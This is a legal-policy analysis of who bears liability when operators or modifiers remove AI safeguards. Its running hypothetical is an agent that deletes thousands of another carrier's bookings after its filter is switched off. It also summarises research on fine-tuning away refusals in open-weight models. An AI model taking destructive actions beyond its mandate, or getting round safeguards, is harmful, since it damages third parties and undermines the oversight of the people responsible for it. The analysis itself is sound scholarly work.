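If a court did impose strict liability, the firm's choice of safeguards might not change. On the figures used earlier, a sensible firm keeps the filter on and drops the approval step under either rule. But strict liability would make the firm bear the expected loss of up to $4,000 a week from working without approvals. Under negligence, the other carrier bears that loss because dropping the approvals was reasonable.

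That cost affects whether the firm uses the agent at all. If the agent saves the firm only $3,000 a week and does $4,000 of damage, strict liability makes it unprofitable, which is a good result. But suppose the faster deliveries are also worth $2,000 a week to the firm's customers, and competition stops the firm from charging for them. The agent now does $5,000 of good and $4,000 of harm, but strict liability would still lead the firm to give it up. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people.

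### Proof by malfunction

Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove by borrowing a rule from product liability. If the steering of a nearly new car locks for no apparent reason, the driver can take the claim to a jury without identifying the faulty part, because sound cars do not normally do that. A claimant harmed by an AI model could likewise reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much as a human criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, or was clearly less safe than people may legitimately expect, though the jury could still find for the developer.

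Deleting several thousand of another company's bookings looks much like criminal damage to data, so the carrier might get its claim against the developer to a jury this way. But in product cases the claimant usually has to rule out other likely causes, including changes somebody made after the sale. The developer would point to the disabled filter, and the carrier could answer that the agent had attempted three mass deletions while the filter was still on.

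Ramakrishnan's proposal is about developers, but a court could apply the same reasoning to an operator. If the carrier proved that the firm had switched off a filter against mass deletions and that a mass deletion followed, the firm would be under pressure to explain itself. This rule would be useful in cases where a safeguard was removed because the firm knows why it made the change and the carrier does not.

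The carrier faces another obstacle regardless of what the operator knew. American negligence law often denies damages for purely financial loss, and the loss from idle lorries may fall into that category unless the court treats the deleted records as damaged property. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care to cover economic injury when a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer. That change might help the carrier more than strict liability would.

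Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that liability cannot replace regulation that applies before harm occurs. Operators are discouraged in the same way. Under negligence, the filter's record of blocked deletions is evidence against the firm, which may therefore prefer a filter that keeps no record. Strict liability reduces this incentive, since ignorance is no defence, but does not remove it, because without records the carrier may struggle to prove whose agent deleted its bookings.

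### A model bill, and the costs of strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* for American states to copy. The bill is sometimes close to strict liability, but a claimant would still have to show that the model was defective under the state's ordinary product law. It covers models that work across several kinds of task and could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they ran without meaningful human control. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has substantially altered the model. To use this exception, the developer must prove that the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that it was the proximate cause of the harm.

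If the agent's model is covered, the logistics firm's developer would probably fail to prove this. Substantial alteration does not include ordinary configuration or use within the limits set out in the developer's documentation, and the developer itself had supplied the settings that switch off the safeguards, so it would remain the manufacturer. The firm would also be liable as a deployer if the model was defective and the firm's own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A court dividing the damages between them would consider who had access to information about the model's risks, so the report on blocked deletions would matter again, but would affect only the size of each share.

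The bill would also let the firm turn one of its weaknesses into an argument against the developer, because a court would have to consider whether people could realistically use the controls that came with the model. An approval step that produces more requests than a dispatcher can read is arguably a poor control, and the developer could not escape liability under the bill just by having provided it. This argument does not excuse the firm for switching off the filter, because nobody had to operate it.

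Any contract term that makes a customer cover the developer's liability would be void, so the developer could not simply pass the cost of removing a safeguard back to the firm that removed it. It could, however, ask a court to make the firm contribute in proportion to its causal role. This seems fair to a small customer who could not test the model, but generous to one who deliberately disabled a safeguard.

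Kahn reports three possible drawbacks of strict liability for AI companies. It might not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. For example, a developer that was liable for everything a logistics firm did with its agent might prefer to book the lorries itself, because it would then control the safeguards.

Liability also has little effect on operators who cannot pay the damages. An operator worth $5 million has the same amount to lose from $5 million of damage as from $500 million. Insurance could help, because an insurer that has to cover large losses will ask which safeguards are on. But insurers are pulling back from AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the US government should counter this. Weil proposes punitive damages where a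 system did modest harm but could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. A court would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, which might involve as much expert argument as a negligence case does.

### Officers convicted because of their position

Damages fall mainly on the firm, and the manager who gave the order may lose nothing. American courts can convict such managers without proof of what they knew. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a company that had shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. The law required only that he had a responsible share in the transaction, not that he was aware of any wrongdoing.

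The Court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. He said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. The Court held that a prosecutor must show that the officer's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. The officer can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent it.

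The Food and Drug Administration had written to Park in 1970 to warn him about rats in a Philadelphia warehouse, more than a year before the first Baltimore inspection. The leading example of liability without knowledge therefore involved someone with good reason to know, much as the judges in the Čelebići case said of the commanders convicted after 1945. Knowledge also affects the sentence. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison terms for two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, after a salmonella outbreak. They said they had not known the eggs were contaminated, but the trial judge found that they knew or should have known of the risk from conditions at their farms.

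In England, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 makes a company guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in making decisions about all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in actually managing them. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending the rule to all offences. The prosecution doesn't have to prove what the company's board knew, but it still has to prove the manager's own state of mind.

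| Element | Superior responsibility | Responsible corporate officer (US) | Senior-manager attribution (England) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is convicted | The superior | The officer | The company, as well as the manager |
| Link to the wrongdoing | Effective control over the people who committed the crime | A position with authority to prevent or correct the violation | The manager's seniority and authority |
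| Underlying wrong | A crime by a subordinate | A violation that requires no guilty mind | A crime by the manager, including any *mens rea* |
| Knowledge | From "should have known" to "consciously disregarded", depending on the court and the accused | None | None by the board; whatever the crime requires of the manager |
| Failure to act | No necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish | Failure to prevent or promptly correct | Not required |
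| Causation | Disputed at the ICC | Not a separate element | Not required between the company's conduct and the crime |
| Typical defence | "I took reasonable measures" | "I was powerless" | "The manager was not senior, or acted without authority" |

The *Park* rule is most like superior responsibility in how it treats control. An officer's title matters more under *Park* than it did at the Yugoslavia tribunal, but the defence of powerlessness makes material ability relevant again. Once an officer offers evidence of powerlessness, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The two rules differ most over the underlying wrong. *Park* does not require a guilty subordinate, so it does not matter that software cannot commit a crime or that the engineer may have thought the filter redundant.

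For the logistics firm, this would require a new statute making it an offence, without proof of fault, for a company's AI system to destroy another company's data. The operations manager would then be guilty because the manager had the authority to restore the filter. The chief executive might be guilty too, even without having heard of the filter. Under the English rule, if it extended to damage to data, the firm would be guilty only if the manager was. A manager who had read the report and taken the risk might have committed a crime of recklessness, which would also count as the firm's crime. If the manager had not read it, probably neither the manager nor the firm would be guilty.

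Imprisoning a chief executive who had never heard of the filter would be hard to defend, though a $250 fine is tolerable. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory and public-welfare offences with modest penalties, and argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express.

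Slabe's alternative is an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on an English offence that makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as essentially negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed. A firm that had switched off its own filter would find this defence very difficult to prove. But Slabe's offence would not apply to the logistics firm, which deployed the agent without developing it. Changing "developed and deployed" to "developed or deployed" would extend the offence to ordinary operators.

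### Making the removal itself an offence

A legislature could instead ban the removal itself, whether or not it causes harm. The US Clean Air Act has for decades prohibited anyone from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emissions controls after it has been sold. The prosecution or regulator has to prove that the person knew they were disabling the device, but not that they knew how much pollution would follow. The maximum civil penalty was originally $2,500 per vehicle, or $25,000 for manufacturers and dealers, and adjustments for inflation have since raised both figures.

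The Act also covers people who make, sell or install parts whose principal effect is to defeat emissions controls, if they know "or should know" that buyers will use them that way. This resembles the test for military commanders, but it concerns what a person should know about a product's obvious purpose rather than about somebody else's crime. A similar rule for AI could cover people who sell tools for stripping refusals from models. The law on aiding and abetting usually doesn't cover them because they don't know of any particular crime. Toolmakers could try to avoid such a rule by labelling their products "for research only", as sellers of car parts have often labelled theirs for racing only.

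The Clean Air Act's ban on removing vehicle emissions controls has not stopped people from doing it. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that owners and garages had removed them from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks in about a decade. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, though civil enforcement could continue. A ban on removing AI safeguards would be harder to enforce, since an inspector can look under a truck for missing parts.

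Regulators also certify a car's design before it goes on sale, so everyone knows which devices have to stay on. An ordinary AI agent has no certified design, and a ban on removing any safeguard would stop a business from deleting a useless approval step. The Clean Air Act allows temporary removal for repairs. The EPA has also long declined to act against people with a reasonable basis, such as test results, for believing that a change does not increase emissions. An AI law could copy both exceptions and apply only to safeguards the developer had listed as essential. If the filter was on that list, the logistics firm's manager would have no defence for disabling it, since neither exception would apply. The offence would be complete as soon as the engineer changed the setting, whether or not the agent deleted anything that night.

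### Presuming intent from a missing guard

Ohio law treats the removal of a safeguard as evidence of the employer's intent. Injured workers normally receive compensation through a state scheme and cannot sue their employer for ordinary carelessness, but they can sue if the employer intended to injure them. Under section 2745.01 of the Ohio Revised Code, an employer who deliberately removes an equipment safety guard is presumed to have had that intent if an injury directly results, unless the employer proves otherwise.

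The Ohio Supreme Court has read this narrowly. In *Hewitt v. L.E. Myers Co.* (2012), an apprentice was burned working on a power line without protective gloves and sleeves. The court held that a guard is a device that shields the operator from a dangerous part of the equipment, so separate protective gear does not count. In *Pixley v. Pro-Pak Industries* (2014), a vehicle with an allegedly disabled safety bumper injured a worker who was not operating it. The court held that the presumption did not apply because the bumper was not there to protect the vehicle's operator.

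The logistics firm's filter was more like a guard than a pair of gloves, since it was built to stop the machine from doing something dangerous. But it protected other companies, so the reasoning in *Pixley* would exclude it. Even if the presumption applied, the manager could easily rebut it by showing that the aim was to book lorries faster.

Presuming intent is also risky for injured people, who may win their claim but find that nobody can pay. In *Hoyle v. DTJ Enterprises* (2015), a carpenter who fell from a scaffold said his supervisor had withheld the pins that secured it because they took too long to use. The court held that the employer's insurance did not cover the claim, because the policy excluded deliberate injury and the statute made the employer liable only for deliberate injury.

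A legislature could instead fix both problems by presuming that anyone who deliberately switches off a safeguard knows what it had recently been blocking, unless they can show that they made reasonable enquiries and found nothing. In a civil case, the manager who never opened the report would then be in the same position as one who had read it. Criminal courts could not go as far. *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) bars American judges from telling a jury that it must presume a defendant's intent from an act, and a mandatory presumption of knowledge would face the same objection, although a judge could still invite the jury to infer knowledge.

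### Revoking the licence

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, makes developers partly responsible for policing the removal of safeguards. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These systems must place hidden markings in the images, video and audio they produce so that people can detect that AI made them. A developer that licenses its system to another business must contractually require that business to keep the marking capability. If the developer learns that the business has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the business must stop using the system. A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. State and local government lawyers can seek an injunction against the business and their legal costs. A 2025 amendment delayed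 the law's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

SB 942 applies regardless of why the business disabled the markings or whether anyone was deceived. However, the 96 hours start only when the developer finds out, so a developer that never checks has little to do. The law also covers only one safeguard and would not apply to the logistics firm. A similar law for action filters would not have helped the carrier, because the agent deleted the bookings on the first night. Such a law might help when an operator leaves a safeguard off for months, if the developer has some way of noticing.

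### The bills in Congress

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, fits the logistics firm's case poorly. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Another requires intent to cause the damage. Nobody at the firm intended unauthorised access or damage, and the agent had permission to make entries in the other carrier's system. After AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in 2026, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert to clients, whether a company could face liability under the CFAA when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law in such cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).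 He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy took a different approach in the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. It would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. That wording applies recklessness to the agent, whereas Roll Call describes the operator's test as liability for reckless deployment. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and Murphy said executives might go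 to prison.

On either description, developers face a stricter test than operators. This makes sense if the aim is to discipline the large AI companies, but the result is strange when an operator removes a safeguard. The logistics firm's developer shipped the agent with a working filter and an approval step, so it probably took reasonable precautions. The manager who never opened the report was careless but not reckless. Both could escape liability, although the firm had the best opportunity to find out what the filter was blocking. The carrier might also have trouble showing that the deletion was hacking, because the agent had permission to use the booking system. A manager who had read the report would be at greater risk of liability, and so would a developer that stripped safeguards from its own agent, since the "should have known" test would apply to the developer.

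The bill could address this gap by applying the developer's test to anyone who disables a safeguard against hacking. Operators who leave the safeguards in place would still be judged by the more lenient recklessness test, but those who switch them off would have to find out what the safeguards had been doing.

Other proposals in Congress concentrate on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The carrier is a third party and the deletion was unintended, so a rule like the SAFE AI Act's could give it a claim against the developer, which has far more money than the logistics firm.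 The developer would reply that it had supplied two safeguards and its customer had switched off both.

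## Whether developers should answer for safeguards that can be removed

The argument that developers shouldn't answer for safeguards other people remove resembles one that machine makers have made for decades when a customer took off a guard and somebody lost a hand. Critics argue that customers predictably remove safeguards that slow them down, so a developer whose safeguards come off easily shares the blame. Supporters see a deliberate removal as an intervening act, a later choice by someone else that becomes the legal cause of the harm. They also warn that nobody would release an open-weight model if they had to pay for whatever strangers did with it.

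### Machine guards in New York

New York's courts have mostly sided with manufacturers. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine. The state's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable when someone else's alteration destroys the usefulness of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". In *Darsan v. Guncalito Corp* (1989), a case about a grinder, the state's Appellate Division rejected the trial judge's view that selling a machine with a detachable guard automatically defeats this defence.

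There is an exception for machines purposely built to run without the guard, and it might apply to the logistics firm's developer. A grinder's guard may have to come off for cleaning, but a setting that turns off an action filter has little purpose except to let the agent run without one. The developer could answer that some customers have their own, better filter.

A manufacturer may also have to warn people about the danger of using a product without its guard. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, involved a worker who lost his hand and forearm in a meat grinder that carried no warning and whose guard his employer had removed. The court held that a claim for failure to warn can survive even when the removal defeats a claim about the design. According to Pfotenhauer's summary, the jury assigned one third of the responsibility to the worker and split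 the rest 95% to 5% between the employer and the manufacturer, which left the manufacturer with about 3.3% of the total. A developer that ships an off switch without explaining what the filter is for could face a similar claim, but it would probably pay only a small part of the damages. At the logistics firm, a warning might have changed nothing, since the firm already had a report on the blocked deletions.

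The defence is weaker if the guard itself was bad. *Hoover v. New Holland* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) concerned a post-hole digger whose owner removed a plastic safety shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair. The machine later caught and severely injured Jessica Bowers. The court let her claim go to trial because there was evidence that a defect in the shield had led to its removal. The carrier could make a similar argument about the overloaded approval step, but not about the filter.

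Some other states, including New Jersey, let a jury consider whether the manufacturer should have expected the alteration. In those states, a developer's liability depends partly on how easily its safeguards can be removed.

### How well safeguards survive tampering

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how harmful 21 open-weight models could become after tampering. They tried nine kinds of tampering, including well-meant retraining on harmless data, and searched through 40 variations of each. For each model, they kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

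Every model scored above 0.74 after the worst tampering. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 in a smaller trial, so size gave no protection. One model had scored 0.64 before any tampering. If that model helped someone commit a crime, its developer could hardly blame its help entirely on the removal of safeguards.

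Five of the 21 models had extra defences against tampering. The most effective of these lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Hossain and colleagues themselves then applied seven defences to three models. None withstood full-strength tampering. Against a much weaker attempt, one carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though it did far less on another. A defence like that might stop a casual tamperer.

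The study has limits. It tested only refusals, mostly in small models, and a high score shows that a model will answer, not that the answer would help a criminal much. But other research also suggests that developers' claims about durability are too optimistic. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small updates to the model), while outside testers confirmed only several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that the six defences it examines erode as training continues. The attacker decides how long to train, so a defence that lasts for a fixed number of steps only increases the training needed to remove the safeguards.

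*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the best evidence that developers could do better. It describes models trained on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile retraining, more than any comparable study the paper lists had tried. Retraining on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either. Filtering works because the model never learns the material, so the protection does not depend on a refusal that someone could remove. It is much less useful for abilities that have ordinary uses. For example, an agent that manages bookings needs to be able to delete them.

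### What a developer should have foreseen

Given these results and 10a Labs' count of stripped models, the developer of a popular open-weight model cannot plausibly call the removal of its refusals unforeseeable. American negligence law also limits the argument about intervening acts. Someone else's deliberate wrong does not necessarily excuse a defendant if the risk of that wrong is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

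But a claimant must still show that the developer was careless, and the research makes this harder in one respect. If no known method makes refusals last, the claimant cannot argue that the developer should have used a better one, only that it should have filtered the training data or kept the model closed. For biological weapons, filtering is a known precaution against an enormous loss, so a developer that skipped it could look negligent under the *Carroll Towing* formula. For a model that writes good code, the only effective precaution may be not to release it, and a court would have to count honest users' losses as part of the burden. Most courts would be reluctant to make that judgment about a whole category of software.

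The developer of a rented model has less excuse, because it can keep its own filters and monitoring running whatever the customer does. If it lets customers turn off an important safeguard, it could at least ask them why or alert a second person at the firm, neither of which takes much effort.

### Why open weights defeat enforcement

An operator who rents a model has a contract with the developer and an account that the developer can close. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have accepted a licence, but the developer often does not know who they are. The model runs on the downloader's own machine, so the developer has no log of what people asked it or what they changed. The developer also cannot add a safeguard to that copy later or take it back. California's requirement to revoke a licence within 96 hours would achieve little here, because the file would still work after the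 licence was revoked.

The people who strip safeguards from models are also hard to find. Many publish under account names, and a file may pass through several accounts before it reaches the person who does the damage. Even showing that the system contained a stripped model may be difficult. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* finds verifiable examples of harm from modified models surprisingly scarce, and suggests this may be because the causal link is hard to prove. It adds that news reports tend to cover the misuse rather than the model. The scarcity is therefore weak evidence that stripped models are harmless.

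The developer may be the only party in the chain whom a victim can identify. This explains much of the appeal of suing developers, but it does not show that they are at fault.

### Regulating the modifier, the developer or neither

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* compares three approaches, which a government could combine. It calls the company that trained a model the upstream developer and anyone who modifies that model a downstream developer.

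| Approach | Reasons for it | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on the people who modify models | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change, and well-meaning modifiers know what the law expects | There are thousands of them, many small; compliance costs could drive some out, and they may know too little about the original model to assess its risks |
| Make the original developer reduce the risks of modification | It covers few companies, which are usually well resourced and already do some of this | The regulator may have no power over the modifier; developers may ban useful changes or watch customers too closely, and cannot predict every change |
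| Add no new duties, but issue guidance or clarify existing negligence law | Guidance needs no legislation, and negligence law can deal with risks that nobody listed in advance | Small firms may ignore guidance; negligence claims come after the harm, and the claimant often lacks the technical evidence |

The paper recommends issuing guidance now and covering the risks of modification in any law that governs the original developers. Such a law could require developers to vet customers before allowing major changes, monitor fine-tuning, or leave a safety margin for changes that customers are likely to make. It would also need to stop a developer from setting up a subsidiary to do retraining that the parent company is forbidden to do.

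The paper concedes that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. Its main recommendation therefore works best for rented models, where the developer already has the most control.

The paper would place duties on modifiers only if monitoring showed that the other measures were not enough. A modifier would be covered if the original model was already regulated and the modifier had "intentionally or knowingly" made significant changes to its safeguards. Other modifiers would be covered if they had reason to believe they had created an unacceptable risk, for instance because the developer had warned them. They would have to register, and then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had contained it, perhaps by confining the model to a restricted environment. The paper suggests a possible exemption where the developer has shown that the model is safe even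 with its safeguards removed.

This test suits the removal of safeguards better than the European Union's one-third compute threshold, which a change that uses little compute never reaches. A regulator would have to prove that the modifier knew they were altering a safeguard, but not that they understood the danger. The test would do nothing about an anonymous modifier, who is unlikely to register.

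### How SB 1047 divided responsibility

California nearly adopted a version of the second approach in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training, they would have had to write a safety plan explaining how they would test the risks of later modifications. The bill expressly counted removing safeguards as a modification.

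Under SB 1047, responsibility would move to the modifier only after retraining that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at an advocacy group that supported the bill, explained that anyone who spent less would have no duties under it. The original developer would answer for a malicious person's version only if its own model had materially helped, and would not be liable if that model was no more use to the criminal than starting from scratch.

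Read literally, the final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude almost every model stripped of its safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, and it might not have mattered, because a developer also had to take care that the original model did not materially enable a critical harm.

The bill required a developer to be able to shut down copies it controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The bill voided contract terms that shifted this liability to customers.

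Critics thought the bill would discourage open release. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* called it "a kind of purgatory for open models". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that developers would not be responsible if someone turned an open model into effectively a different one, as MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. This did little to reassure developers worried about stripped copies, since removing refusals costs far less than the bill's $10 million threshold for fine-tuning. thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argued that ending a developer's responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tuned its model would amount to having no rules for open models at all. That argument is persuasive for refusals, because a developer could satisfy such a law with safeguards that it knew would last only a day.

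Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but for a different reason. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The veto therefore did not settle who should answer for a modified model. The bill's successor, SB 53, was milder. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes amendments under which developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control.

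### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

The argument revived in July 2026, after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

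*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft, concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that prohibition is still the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A claimant could use the concession against any signatory that publishes open weights as evidence that the company expected to lose control, though it would not show that publishing was careless.

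Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that openness makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might use a model to make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence took years. He wrote that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not help because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

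Techdirt (2026), a technology news site, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while asking for measures that would have a similar effect. It argued that a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety, because testing would catch a dangerous model however it was trained. It also warned that compulsory testing can become a formality that only the largest companies can afford. Anthropic sells closed models and has released no open ones, so it would benefit from both measures. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them need chips.

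Techdirt is right that distillation has little to do with whether safeguards last, and Amodei defends restricting it mainly as a way to slow authoritarian governments. Techdirt's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. Users of open-source software install repairs because they want to be safe, but a person who strips a model's safeguards wants the flaw and will not install the repair.

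Mandatory testing could help settle the disagreement, but only if the testers also examine a copy with its refusals removed. An open model that passes with its safeguards on may fail a week after release if someone has removed them. In court, a developer that had tested a stripped copy and found it harmless would have a good defence, while one that had found it dangerous and published it anyway would have to explain why.

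### Sellers, hosts and businesses that can be found

A company that sells stripped models can usually be traced through its customers, bank account or address. If it did the stripping itself, the European Union's Product Liability Directive may already treat it as a manufacturer, and a rule like the US Clean Air Act's could cover those who sell only the tools. Criminal law can go further for models with no legitimate purpose. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill proposed an offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse material, which would let prosecutors act before a particular image appears.

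Hosts such as Hugging Face and GitHub are also easy to identify, and both signed the July letter. 10a Labs found thousands of stripped models by searching public pages, so a host could find them too. Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies, so a host could remove many of them by dealing with very few people. The original stripped models come from many more accounts and would take more work to remove.

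Making hosts liable is harder. In the European Union, a host is generally not liable for illegal material until it knows about it and fails to act quickly, and a stripped model is not usually illegal in itself. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over information that other people supply, but it is unclear whether a model's weights count as such information. A legislature could create a narrower duty by requiring hosts to verify the identity of anyone who uploads or downloads a capable model with its refusals removed, much as OpenAI vets the security professionals who use less restricted versions of its models. Safety researchers could still get the models they need. The duty would not affect copies that people had already downloaded, and some users would move to less careful hosts abroad.

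Companies that rent out computing power are a less promising target. SB 1047 would have required them to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example, takes about 24 million times less computing than that, so it would not trigger such a check.

Businesses that use stripped models are easier to hold liable. Amodei's remark about legitimate businesses suggests that these defendants will more often be careless than malicious, and ordinary negligence law handles carelessness best. Suppose the logistics firm had not rented its agent but built it on a stripped model from an anonymous account. Even though the firm had removed nothing itself, the carrier could argue that a reasonable firm would not give such a model access to other companies' records without testing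 it and adding its own safeguards. The firm could not reply that the developer had supplied an off switch, and it would have little chance of making the anonymous account pay a share of the damages.

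## Whether an operator who removes safeguards still has effective control

Ordinary negligence law can deal with a firm that builds its agent on a model stripped of its safeguards. A prosecutor who relied on superior responsibility would also have to prove effective control, which means the material ability to prevent the harm or punish whoever caused it. Safeguards supply much of that ability. An approval step lets a dispatcher refuse a deletion, and monitoring lets someone notice one in progress. An operator who removes these safeguards has less power over the agent, so removing more of them could make effective control harder to prove.

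Suppose a court accepts that an AI agent can be a "digital subordinate", as Scharf and Bazzy propose, and that two managers at the logistics firm are on trial. One disabled only the action filter. The other also disabled the monitoring and the off switch, and gave the agent permanent passwords to other carriers' systems. The second manager behaved much worse, but has a better argument that nobody at the firm could have prevented the deletions. If that argument succeeded, a firm that had removed one safeguard would have a reason to remove the rest.

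### Control at the moment of removal

A court could look at what each manager could do just before the removal. Both had full control at that point, so the second manager would gain nothing by destroying it. This approach has some support in how armies use autonomous weapons. Miller, writing as a US Army lawyer in *Command Responsibility* (2021), points out that commanders control an operation as a whole, largely by planning it, rather than every pull of a trigger. He imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and occasionally mistakes civilian vehicles for them. Its commander can restrict it to roads far from towns, run it when traffic is light, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away.

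Miller also says that a commander must decide beforehand whether a weapon should carry on without supervision if enemy jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If the law requires supervision in those circumstances, the commander must set the weapon to stop attacking. On this view, losing contact does not excuse the commander, who chose what the weapon would do next. The manager who disabled the off switch made a similar choice.

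Timing is the main difficulty. In 2009, the pre-trial judges in *Bemba* held that superiors are liable only if they had effective control by the time the crimes were imminent. The logistics firm's agent deleted the bookings on the night the safeguard was removed, so a court might treat the two events as close enough in time. A court would find that much harder if the agent had run for a year before deleting anything. The prosecution must also prove that the manager knew or had warning of the crime, and few people who remove a safeguard have warning of a crime that happens a year later.

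### Loss of control as prior fault

Criminal law often refuses to let people benefit from an incapacity they brought on themselves. A signalman who gets drunk on duty cannot escape blame for a train crash by proving he was unconscious when the train passed. Similarly, under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, extreme intoxication can be a defence, but not for someone who got drunk voluntarily while knowing, or disregarding the risk, that they were likely to commit a crime in that state. A court could likewise prevent a manager from relying on a loss of control they had knowingly risked.

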